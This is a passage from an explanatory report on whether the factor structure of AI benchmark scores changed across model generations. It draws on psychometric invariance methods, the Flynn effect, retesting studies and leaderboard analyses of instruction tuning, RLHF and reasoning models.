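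Whole factors can appear or vanish for the same reason. The ADeLe Team points out that an ability won't show up as a factor if nearly all models of a generation have it, or nearly all lack it, because it doesn't separate them. Following instructions might look like a major ability while only some models have had instruction tuning, then disappear from the analysis once they all have. The team promotes its own alternative to factor analysis, which rates tasks on 18 abilities chosen in advance, but this criticism doesn't depend on whether that method works.

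**Saturated tests** are harder to correct for. When most models already answer 95% of the questions correctly, extra ability adds almost nothing to their scores, so the loading in a straight-line equation really does fall. The remaining differences may come largely from ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. An S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI allows for the flattening, but it can't recover differences that the test no longer detects. Saturation affects many benchmarks. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025.

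**Benchmarks get replaced** as models saturate them. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models do well on it, and that different companies' reports have few benchmarks in common. A researcher comparing eras may therefore be comparing different benchmarks as well as different models. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, only 42% of the cells contain a score. Coverage ranges from 77% for MMLU to 21% for SWE-bench Verified, and the gaps depend on time because the earliest models were never tested on the newest benchmarks. Filling the gaps with predictions based on the other scores builds the old correlations into the new data, which makes the structure look more stable than it is. Dropping incomplete models avoids this but leaves a small and unusual sample. The ADeLe Team notes that scales like the ECI can also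 shift as models and benchmarks enter the dataset.

**Counting fine-tunes as independent models** makes results look more precise than they are. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that many are variants of a few base models: fine-tunes (versions with further training), merges (combinations of several models' parameters) and quantizations (copies that store the parameters less precisely). The paper calls this "pseudo-replication" and warns that it also biases the estimated structure towards the most popular families. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 models in 20 families of 50, with a correlation of 0.8 between members of the same family. By a standard formula for clustered samples, their average score is only as precise as one from about 25 independent models. If one family dominates the old era and another dominates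 the new, the difference between two base models can be mistaken for a difference between two training methods.

**Small samples** can produce estimates that are too high or too low. Krakauer's four periods contain three, eight, seven and four models with scores on all four benchmarks. If two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.81 in a sample of eight models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.96. With four models, it would run from −0.68 to almost 1. With three models, two components always account for all the variance, so the first must account for at least half, even if the benchmarks have nothing in common.

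### Tools for comparing two structures

The congruence coefficient compares two sets of loadings on the same benchmarks. If the loadings are $a_j$ in the old era and $b_j$ in the new one, it is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 \, \sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Tucker's congruence coefficient compares two sets of factor loadings and equals 1 when they are proportional. Researchers can calculate it from the loadings in two published papers, without the original scores, as long as both papers cover the same benchmarks. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.95 as showing that the factors are equal. That standard is too lenient for a general factor, because loadings that are all positive produce a high coefficient almost automatically. For example, if the loadings of five benchmarks change from 0.9 each to 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient is still 0.96, even though three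 of the benchmarks now depend much less on the factor.

When the loadings come from PCA, the coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the first components, so the two measures are equivalent. A coefficient of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Analysts can calculate the angle from the correlations in each era, but they also need to know how large an angle would arise by chance.

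Krakauer addressed this by adding models in order of release and measuring how far the first component turned at each step. With five benchmarks, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees, while most steps turned it by one to three. But removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample of 19 models turned it by 5.6 degrees, so most of that movement may reflect one unusual model rather than a difference between older and newer models. With four benchmarks, the component never turned by more than 0.57 degrees, which Krakauer takes as evidence that the general factor was "structurally invariant". That conclusion is too strong, because when all the benchmarks correlate highly, the first component weights them almost equally regardless of other changes, and each step added only one model to the sample.

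Neither the coefficient nor the angle uses average scores. In the example where the forecast for the untested skill was wrong by 0.68, the coefficient is exactly 1 and the angle is zero.

Multi-group factor analysis can detect that failure. The analyst fits the equation to both eras at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, and then with equal intercepts too, checking at each step whether the fit gets noticeably worse. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a common criterion is a drop of more than about 0.01 in the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit. Many researchers prefer this to the older chi-square test, which is sensitive to sample size and often too strict. In the five-benchmark example, the model with equal loadings would fit perfectly, but the model that also has equal intercepts would not.

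The method requires each era's averages and covariances on the same benchmarks, estimated from many models. With five benchmarks and one factor, the least restrictive version estimates 15 quantities per era. Standard estimation fails if an era has fewer than six models, and by the usual rules of thumb, a reliable answer requires a hundred or more. Leading developers release far fewer than that in one era. Open leaderboards have enough entries, but using them brings back the pseudo-replication problem.

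The analyst also has to choose which structure to test, and good fit alone is not a reliable basis for that choice. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures on more than 4,000 leaderboard models. The most flexible one, with a general factor plus correlated specific factors, scored best on a conventional measure of fit. But it predicted answers held out of the analysis much less accurately than a simpler version with uncorrelated specific factors, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If the structure is too flexible, some of the apparent differences between eras may just be noise that it has fitted.

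When few AI models are available, a MIMIC model (multiple indicators, multiple causes) may be more practical. It analyzes all the AI models together and treats the training era as a possible cause of their scores. The era can affect the general factor, which moves all the benchmarks in proportion to their loadings, or it can affect individual benchmarks directly. In the five-benchmark example, if the analyst treats the other three benchmarks as unaffected, the effect on the factor would be 0 and the direct effect on each of the two lifted benchmarks would be 2. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this approach needs smaller samples than multi-group analysis. But the standard version assumes equal loadings across eras, so it can detect changed intercepts and miss changed loadings. Other versions handle continuous variables such as age, and could in principle use a model's release date instead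 of dividing models into eras.

Full invariance is rare even in surveys of people, so researchers often settle for partial invariance, in which at least two tests keep the same loadings and intercepts. The analyst uses these stable tests to put both groups on one scale and lets the loadings and intercepts of the other tests differ between groups. In the example, letting the two lifted intercepts change brings the estimated rise in the factor to zero and makes the forecast for the untested skill correct. Simulations have given conflicting results about how well partial invariance works in general. In a related method, alignment, the analyst looks for the solution in which most loadings and intercepts match and only a few differ. Assuming that most match is reasonable when a training method targets a few benchmarks, but it could mislead if developers have optimised their models for most of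 the tests in the set.

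## Have human test scores ever risen without a rise in general ability?

When people retake an ability test, their scores usually go up, but the evidence suggests that their general ability doesn't. Average IQ scores rose much more, by about 30 points, over the twentieth century, and psychologists still disagree about how much of that was a real gain in ability. They can at least study the question using large samples of people from different decades who took the same tests, while AI researchers mostly lack comparable data.

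### The Flynn effect

An IQ score compares a person with a reference sample, whose scores the test's publisher scales to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a later generation takes the same test and averages 106 against the old reference sample, scores have risen by six points. Psychologists call such rises the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented them in the 1980s. In his 1987 study of 14 countries, Flynn found gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation.

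The largest synthesis is by Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*. They combined 271 samples, with almost four million people from 31 countries, covering 1909 to 2013. Scores rose by an average of 0.28 points a year, or about two standard deviations over the whole period. The gains differed by type of test:

| Type of test | Example of a task | Points gained per year |
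|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | Continuing a number series | 0.41 |
| Spatial | Recognising a rotated cube | 0.30 |
| Full-scale (a mixture) | An average over several subtests | 0.28 |
| Crystallized (knowledge) | Naming a country's capital | 0.21 |

Individual subtests differ even more. Flynn later calculated that Americans taking the Wechsler test for children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common. They gained only about 4 points on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. All three subtests load strongly on the general factor, which psychologists call *g*, so a rise in *g* alone should have lifted them by similar amounts.

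The gains have also slowed. In Pietschnig and Voracek's data, fluid scores rose by 0.22 points a year after 1985, and crystallized scores by only 0.04 points a year after 1987. *The negative Flynn Effect* (Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn, 2016) found nine studies, from seven countries, that reported falling scores. But according to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Trahan and colleagues put the gain on the Stanford–Binet and Wechsler tests at 2.93 points a decade and found no sign that it was shrinking.

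### The method of correlated vectors

The psychologist Arthur Jensen popularised a simple way to check whether gains like these are gains in *g*. It has three steps.

1. Find each subtest's loading on the general factor.
2. Find each subtest's gain between the two generations, in standard deviations.
3. Correlate the two lists.

If only the general factor had risen, each subtest would have gained in proportion to its loading on that factor, and the correlation between gains and loadings would be 1. A correlation near zero or below suggests that something else produced much of the gain.

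Some early studies found that scores had risen most on the most *g*-loaded subtests, while others found no relation or a negative one. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) pooled the studies that had at least seven subtests, which came to five papers with 11 data points and 16,663 people. After corrections for statistical artefacts, the correlation between *g* loading and score gain was −0.38, so scores tended to rise less on subtests with higher loadings.

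This evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of people tested, because the method calculates correlations across subtests, not across people. In a single study with ten subtests, a correlation of −0.38 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.81 to 0.33, however many people took the tests. Pooling 11 results helps, but they aren't fully independent because IQ test batteries resemble one another.

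A more basic problem is that a negative correlation is compatible with a large rise in general ability. This invented example shows why. Suppose the general factor rises by 0.5 standard deviations, and three of the five subtests also gain for reasons of their own:

| Subtest | Loading | Gain from the general factor | Subtest's own gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
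| B | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

General ability accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain, but the correlation between loadings and total gains is −0.88, so an analyst might conclude that general ability had nothing to do with the gains. The method can also err in the other direction. If schools taught only the skills on subtests A and B, the correlation would be positive without any rise in general ability.

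The loadings are also open to interpretation. *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* (Kan, Wicherts and colleagues, 2013) analysed 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants and found that the more a subtest depended on culturally acquired knowledge, as a vocabulary test does, the more variance it shared with general intelligence. A negative correlation between loadings and gains might therefore mean only that people's reasoning improved more than their vocabulary.

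Pietschnig and Voracek's evidence on this point has the same weakness. They concluded that the gains were not on *g* because scores rose more on tests with low *g* loadings. But they followed earlier research and counted all crystallized tests as high in *g*, full-scale tests as medium and fluid tests as low, rather than using each test's own loading. Their result therefore mostly restates the finding that fluid scores rose faster than crystallized ones. Many psychologists consider Raven's Progressive Matrices, a fluid test in which people complete visual patterns, one of the best single measures of *g*. If fluid tests belong at the top of the ranking, the same data support the opposite conclusion.

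### Testing invariance between generations

Multi-group factor analysis is a better tool, because it uses the subtests' averages and covariances together. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied it to five comparisons between generations:

| Who took the test | Test | Years compared |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults | Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale | 1967–68 and 1998–99 |
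| Danish military draftees | The draft board's own test | 1988 and 1998 |
| Dutch secondary school students | Differential Aptitude Test | 1984 and 1994–95 |
| Dutch children | RAKIT, a Dutch test battery | Early 1980s and early 1990s |
| Estonian children | National Intelligence Test | 1934–36 and 1997–98 |

If measurement invariance had held, a rise in the underlying factors could have explained all the gains. But invariance failed in all five comparisons, mainly at the scalar level. On some subtests, people with the same underlying abilities had different expected scores depending on their generation.

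Test scores can rise without a rise in general ability if people guess more. Suppose a test has 40 questions with five options each, and two people each know 30 of the answers. The first leaves the other ten blank and scores 30. The second guesses and can expect to score 32. If later generations guess more, their scores will rise on multiple-choice tests but not on tests where people must write their own answers. Pietschnig and Voracek cite direct tests showing that guessing contributed to the gains, but they doubt it was the main cause, because scores were already rising before speeded multiple-choice tests became common and also rose on knowledge tests that leave little room for guessing.

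The failure of invariance means that gains in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure can't explain the whole rise in scores, though they may explain a good part of it. Estimates of that part depend on which subtests a researcher treats as stable. The failure also undermines simple comparisons of IQ scores across generations. If an earlier cohort averaged 100 and a later cohort averages 110 on the same test, the ten-point difference mixes a change in ability with a change in how the test works.

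The comparisons also differ in time span, from ten years to more than sixty. Invariance failed even over a decade, among Danish draftees who took the same test for the same purpose.

### The case for a real improvement in reasoning

Some psychologists think that part of the gain is a real improvement in abstract reasoning. Flynn was sceptical at first. He argued in 1987 that such a large rise in intelligence would have produced a cultural renaissance too obvious to miss. He later proposed that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things by abstract categories and to reason about hypothetical situations. If asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child is more likely to say that they're both mammals, which earns full marks on the Similarities subtest.

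This account fits the uneven gains well, because Similarities and Raven's Progressive Matrices reward abstract classification, while vocabulary and arithmetic depend more on what people have learned. On this account, the disagreement is also partly about definitions. A new habit of abstract thinking is useful well beyond IQ tests, but it could spread through a population without making people better at everything that correlates with *g*.

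Several of Pietschnig and Voracek's findings also fit a real change better than they fit growing familiarity with tests:

- Gains slowed from about 0.72 points a year between the world wars to 0.21 during the Second World War, which may reflect poor nutrition and stress, although Pietschnig and Voracek didn't test this.
- Earlier studies found gains among infants, who have had no schooling and no practice with tests.
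- Outside the testing room, top chess players have become younger, and the numbers of scientific articles and patents have grown.

The last of these is weak evidence, because better training methods could make chess players stronger at an earlier age, and the number of scientific articles depends heavily on how many scientists there are and what their employers reward.

Education probably explains part of the gain. Pietschnig and Voracek have "little doubt" that it played a role, partly because knowledge scores rose and adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests. But they don't think better education can explain the large gains on fluid tests, and scores still rose substantially in a study that controlled for education.

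The strongest reason to doubt that the entire gain was real is its size. By the norms of the 1990s, the Americans who took the Stanford–Binet test in 1932 had an average IQ of about 80. With a standard deviation of 15, about a quarter of them would have scored below 70, a traditional cutoff for intellectual disability, and only about one in 2,300 would have scored above 130. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans in 1932 were intellectually disabled in any practical sense. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Wikipedia quotes on this comparison, thought it remained controversial whether intelligence itself had risen. Most likely, abstract reasoning did improve, general ability rose by much less than the scores, and nobody has measured precisely how much of the gain reflects general ability.

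### Coaching and retesting

Retesting is easier to interpret than the Flynn effect because the same people take both tests. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 107 samples with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations. That equals about four IQ points, or as much as the Flynn effect produced in 14 years. Gains were larger when people also received coaching and when the two tests were identical.

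Coaching for admission tests has a smaller effect than its sellers claim. Students who pay for a course often differ from those who don't in ways that would have raised their scores anyway, so a simple comparison is misleading. Briggs discusses this problem in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* and cites a 1999 study in which Powers and Rock accounted for it. They estimated that commercial coaching added 13 to 18 points on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admission test, where scores run from 200 to 800 with a standard deviation of about 100. CBS News reported in *Is Extra Test Prep Worth It?* that Briggs's own analysis of a national survey put the average gain at no more than about 20 points on the full 1,600-point test. In *The impact of test preparation on performance of large-scale educational tests*, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of large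 educational tests and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations across 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42.

Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) tested whether the score gains from retesting were gains in general ability. They applied the method of correlated vectors to 64 test–retest studies with 26,990 participants. After corrections, the correlation between *g* loadings and score gains was −1.00, and they concluded that the gains contained no *g*. The objections to the method apply here too, and a correlation can't show by itself that the gain in *g* was exactly zero. But the conclusion is much more plausible for retesting than for the Flynn effect, because there is little reason to think that taking a test once makes someone generally more intelligent. The corresponding correlation for the Flynn effect was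 only −0.38, which suggests that a century of practice at taking tests doesn't fully explain it.

Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on correlated vectors. They studied 941 candidates who took a cognitive ability test in a real selection process. They compared repeat candidates' first and second attempts, and compared repeat candidates with first-time candidates tested on the same occasion. The first attempts showed no measurement bias. On the retest, the factor behind the scores depended less on *g* and more on memory. Candidates may have been recalling questions or methods from their first attempt instead of working out the answers.

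The retest scores also stopped predicting the outcome that the test was supposed to predict. This finding is the most relevant to forecasting, because a selection test is useful only if its scores predict performance elsewhere. However, this was one study of one selection process. People who retake a selection test are also mostly those who did badly the first time, so range restriction may account for some of the lost predictive power.

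### What carries over to AI models

The human evidence gives forecasters good reason to expect the largest gains on tests that resemble the training. Coached candidates gain more than uncoached ones, and people who retake an identical test gain more than those who take a new version. An AI model trained on a benchmark's question format may well show the same pattern. Lievens and colleagues' design suggests checking whether scores after the new training still predict performance on a different kind of task, which a high score on the trained benchmark can't show.

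The method of correlated vectors carries over less well to AI benchmarks. It needs many tests with widely different loadings, and benchmarks tend to have similar ones. In Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, for example, no loading was below 0.77. With so little variation, one unusual benchmark could change the sign of the correlation.

Real and artificial gains are also harder to separate in AI than in people. When a person retakes a test, psychologists can attribute most of the improvement to practice because little else about the person has changed. A new AI model may have had more pretraining, better data and more practice on test-like problems, so its scores can contain both a large real gain and a large artificial one. The developer also chooses the training and usually knows which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. The generations in the Flynn effect were not deliberately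 raised to do well on tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices. Test-specific gains could therefore be much larger in AI than in the Flynn effect, although a developer could also choose to train for breadth.

People in a human sample are also more independent of one another than AI models are. Two Danish draftees from 1998 grew up in the same society but learned separately, whereas many AI models are variants of the same base model. A difference between two generations of models may come from a few decisions at a few companies.

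Finally, AI benchmarks don't last long enough for the kind of comparison that Wicherts and colleagues made. The same test gave informative scores for Estonian children in both the 1930s and the 1990s, but few benchmarks could do so for both GPT-3 and today's leading models. Researchers have to link the two through the models and benchmarks in between, as the ECI does, and assume at each link that training didn't change what those benchmarks measured.

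## How did instruction tuning and RLHF change the correlations among benchmarks?

When OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, some of its scores rose and others fell. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tuned models also gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. But RLHF lowered scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag and on French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax".

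They tried to reduce the tax by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the RLHF training. For the largest model, with no worked examples in the prompt, the results on two of the tests were:

| | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with text prediction mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| DROP (F1 score) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The remedy more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag but recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. Some of the DROP loss may be due to style, because the F1 score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a short reference answer, so a correct answer written as a full, polite sentence scores lower.

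The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the model's capability. That is reasonable for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test, but gains and losses can cancel out in an average. The comparison also left out the free-response questions, because the untuned model was less able to follow the instructions.

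Both comparisons use a single developer's models, so they can show that scores changed but not how the correlations among benchmarks changed. To study the correlations, researchers need many models that different people have tuned in different ways.

### Six possible structures for one leaderboard

The largest such collection is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for openly available models. Hardy and colleagues analysed 4,287 of its models and almost 88 million individual answers. The leaderboard used six benchmarks:

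- **IFEval** gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- **MuSR** requires several steps of informal "soft" reasoning about a long story, such as a murder mystery.
- **MMLU-Pro** is a harder version of MMLU.
- **MATH Level 5** contains hard competition problems.
- **GPQA** and **BIG-Bench Hard** (BBH) test graduate-level science and difficult reasoning.

The benchmarks have more than 20,000 questions in total, too many to analyse together. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew hundreds of small random samples of questions, fitted six candidate structures to each sample and combined the results. In the table, better structures have a lower misfit (RMSEA) and a higher AUC for predicting answers held out of the analysis.

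| Structure | Misfit | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six uncorrelated specific factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus six correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

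They chose the fifth structure, a bifactor model. The first predicts answers equally well, but it implies that the benchmarks are uncorrelated, when they are clearly correlated. The single general factor leaves out whatever else questions from the same benchmark have in common.

The chosen structure is still only an approximation, with a comparative fit index of 0.84, well below the usual standard of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. Nearly half of the bifactor model's advantage over a single general factor on that index remained. So part of the advantage comes from the model's flexibility, and the evidence for the specific factors is weaker than for the general one.

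### Chat formatting and the specific factors

Hardy and colleagues then asked which kinds of model score high on each factor. Their regression is, in simplified form:

$$\theta_{id} = \alpha_d + \beta_d x_i + \gamma_d^{\top} w_i + u_{c(i),d} + \varepsilon_{id}$$

Here $\theta_{id}$ is model $i$'s position on factor $d$, and $x_i$ is the base-10 logarithm of its number of parameters. The list $w_i$ contains its labels on the leaderboard, such as "chat model" or "pretrained". The term $u_{c(i),d}$ allows for differences between the people and companies that uploaded the models, so that one prolific uploader can't dominate the result. The coefficients are in units of roughly one standard deviation:

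| | General factor | IFEval factor | MuSR factor | MMLU-Pro factor | MATH factor | GPQA factor | BBH factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.52 | +0.13 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Chat formatting | −0.22 | +1.82 | −1.03 | +0.08 | +0.29 | −0.66 | −0.03 |
| "Chat model" label | −1.05 | −0.84 | +0.52 | −0.31 | −0.92 | +0.42 | +0.02 |
| "Pretrained" label | −1.19 | −0.86 | +0.70 | −0.40 | −0.61 | +0.14 | +0.01 |

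Size and chat formatting have almost opposite profiles. Bigger models score higher on the general factor and have some extra advantage on MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of knowledge. Size makes almost no difference to the IFEval factor, where chat formatting makes a very large one. (Bigger models do still follow instructions better, because IFEval scores also depend on the general factor. They just have no further advantage on IFEval beyond that.)

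The gain on the IFEval factor comes with a loss on the MuSR factor, which Hardy and colleagues suggest may be another alignment tax. The evidence for the gain is much stronger than the evidence for the loss. The IFEval coefficient hardly varied across the random samples of questions, while the MuSR coefficient varied so much that, if the variation is roughly normal, about one sample in six would give a positive value. The MuSR factor also has a reliability of only 0.29, compared with 0.68 for the IFEval factor. However, all the structures tended to predict a closer relation between IFEval and MuSR questions than the data contained, which points to a trade-off.

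At the same size, chat models are 0.14 higher than pretrained models on the general factor and 0.02 higher on the IFEval factor, so the "chat model" label, which covers RLHF and similar methods, makes little difference by itself. The label's coefficients, −1.05 on the general factor and −0.84 on the IFEval factor, seem to contradict the findings above, but they don't mean that RLHF made models worse. The published code treats model types as mutually exclusive categories, so each coefficient compares one type with a reference category that isn't in the table.

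Most people who upload a chat model would also want chat formatting, so the two chat rows can be added. Subtracting the pretrained row from their sum gives −0.08 on the general factor, +1.84 on the IFEval factor and −1.21 on the MuSR factor. These results have no published margins of error, but a typical tuned model seems to differ from a pretrained one mainly on the specific factors.

The formatting label records whether the leaderboard put its questions to the model as a conversation, which is mostly useful for models that had instruction tuning. Some of the +1.82 therefore reflects the training, and some may reflect a better way of testing a model that already had the training.

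Hardy and colleagues' analysis of the raw scores supports the same conclusion without relying on the factors. After allowing for size, differences in tuning and deployment explained 1.1% of the variance by moving all six benchmarks together, and 4.6% by moving them differently. (This category also includes technical choices such as merging several models and storing parameters less precisely.)

These results are all associations, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as causal. Uploaders supplied the labels, many of which may be wrong, and those who used chat formatting may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 and never included the leading commercial models.

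### Comparing models that share a base

Two tuned models often differ in their pretraining as well as their tuning. For example, a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 might beat a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3 at maths because Qwen2.5 was already better at it. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treated the base model as a confounder, a common cause that can make two abilities look related when neither affects the other. They identified the base of 3,360 models on the same leaderboard and compared each model only with others built on the same base.

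Jin and colleagues ran a separate PCA on the fine-tunes of each of eight popular base models and kept the first three components. For five of the bases (two versions of Llama 3 and three of Qwen), these components spanned nearly the same space, with distances of 0.03 or less on a scale where 0 means identical. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B were 0.23 to 0.36 away from those five. How fine-tunes differ from one another can therefore depend on their base model. Jin and colleagues also predicted hidden scores of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes more accurately from other fine-tunes of that base than from the whole leaderboard.

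Their next step was to look for a causal order among three hidden abilities. They assumed that the abilities relate to benchmark scores in the same way for every base, while the strength of the links between abilities can vary. An algorithm first separated the differences among each base's fine-tunes into statistically independent sources. It then searched for an ordering in which each source directly affects one ability and reaches the others only through that ability. The best ordering was:

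1. general ability, which tracks BBH and MMLU-Pro
2. instruction following, which tracks IFEval
3. advanced maths, which tracks MATH Level 5

An arrow from one ability to a later one means that training the first should also improve the second. The model fit well, with an inexactness of 0.04 (0 would be perfect). But Jin and colleagues got that figure after dropping Qwen2-7B, which fit less well. The result therefore covers four base models selected partly because their results agreed. Their project page explains that when they added two smaller base models, the link from general ability to instruction following proved fragile, and the first factor now represented a trade-off between the two. The link from instruction following to maths remained.

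They also tested the ordering experimentally by fine-tuning base models on roughly 500 instructions from IFEval itself and retesting them on all six benchmarks. For comparison, they averaged the scores of the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models built on each base, leaving out maths specialists. The table gives the change from the untuned base model, in percentage points.

| Base model | Tuning | IFEval | MATH | BBH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MuSR |
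|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | IFEval only | +38 | 0 | +3 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| | Leaderboard average | +41 | +6 | +5 | +2 | −3 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval only | +17 | +5 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| | Leaderboard average | +28 | +10 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | IFEval only | +19 | +3 | +2 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| | Leaderboard average | +46 | +26 | +3 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | IFEval only | +47 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
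| | Leaderboard average | +41 | +4 | +6 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Tuning only on IFEval raised IFEval scores substantially, as expected, but most other scores changed little. Scores on the four benchmarks in the columns to the right of MATH moved by no more than four points.

The evidence for a link between instruction following and maths is mixed. Both Qwen models improved at maths, and Jin and colleagues suggest that better instruction following helps a model present its answers in the required format. Llama-3-8B didn't improve, although their fitted model implies a gain of about nine points. The link may also come partly from how the factors are defined, because the formula for the instruction-following factor gives MATH a weight of 0.77, not far below the 0.93 for IFEval.

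The leaderboard averages are more consistent with an alignment tax than the experiment's results are. GPQA scores fell for all four base models, and MuSR scores fell for three. Most of these drops are small, and a two-point change on MuSR could easily be chance because the benchmark has only about 700 questions. The eight-point drop on GPQA for Qwen2.5-14B is harder to attribute to chance. It might come from the tuning, the chat format or something else these models share.

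### Weaker general factor, new dimension or shifted scores?

The evidence best supports the view that tuning shifted scores on a few benchmarks, which in invariance testing is a change in those benchmarks' intercepts. Tuning greatly raised instruction-following scores, often raised maths scores, and usually had only small effects on the other benchmarks.

Pooling tuned and untuned models in one sample can make score shifts caused by tuning look like a new dimension, just as pooling models from two eras can. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.64 within each group, and tuning raises scores on the first by one standard deviation and lowers scores on the second by half a standard deviation. If half the models are tuned, the correlation across the whole sample falls to 0.45, and a factor analysis may produce an "instruction-following" factor that mostly separates tuned models from untuned ones.

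If that explanation is right, the extra dimension should fade once nearly every model has had similar tuning. Haznitrama and colleagues found results consistent with this in data from Artificial Analysis, a company that mostly tests models that developers have already tuned for users. They found support for only one factor using a standard check for the number of factors, which compares the data with random numbers. But they used different benchmarks, which could explain the single factor equally well. Tuned models can also still differ in instruction following, because some developers put more work into it than others.

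There is little sign that tuning weakened the general factor, but the leaderboard studies would have had difficulty detecting such a change. Hardy and colleagues' regression assumes that every benchmark has the same loadings in tuned and untuned models. Like the standard MIMIC model, it can detect a changed intercept but would miss a changed loading. The general factor on this leaderboard may also be largely a measure of size. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the total variation in scores to size, and Kearns, using data from the same leaderboard, found that the dominant factor disappeared in a statistical model that treats size as a separate influence on several capabilities. Tuning doesn't change a model's parameter count, so a factor that mostly tracks size would look stable even if tuning changed the relations among abilities.

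A direct test would apply the same tuning to many base models and estimate the factor loadings before and after. Jin and colleagues' experiment has the right design, but four base models are too few to estimate loadings, so it can only measure changes in scores.

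## Did the factor structure change when reasoning models arrived?

Nobody has yet shown that it did. A general factor still dominates in samples that include reasoning models, and the remaining differences between leading models seem to depend more on who made them than on whether they reason before answering. The main argument for a change comes from Krakauer, who thinks the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and has weakened since.

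### Krakauer's four eras

Krakauer took 39 models released by seven organisations between February 2019 and December 2025, divided them into four eras, and ran a separate PCA for each era on scores from MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition problems. Only 22 of the models had scores on all four benchmarks.

| Era | What was new | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue (published) | Second eigenvalue (corrected) |
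|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Scaling laws, basic RLHF | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | More competition, new architectures | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | Reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

A component's eigenvalue is its variance when every benchmark is scaled to have a variance of 1. Many analysts ignore components with eigenvalues below 1 because they explain less variance than a single benchmark has.

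Krakauer's explanation is that developers in 2023 were all training bigger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Developers later began to specialise, and reasoning models added a new dimension. This is sensible, and the shares in the table fall in the expected order, but the row for reasoning models is the weakest part of the evidence.

### How much can four models show?

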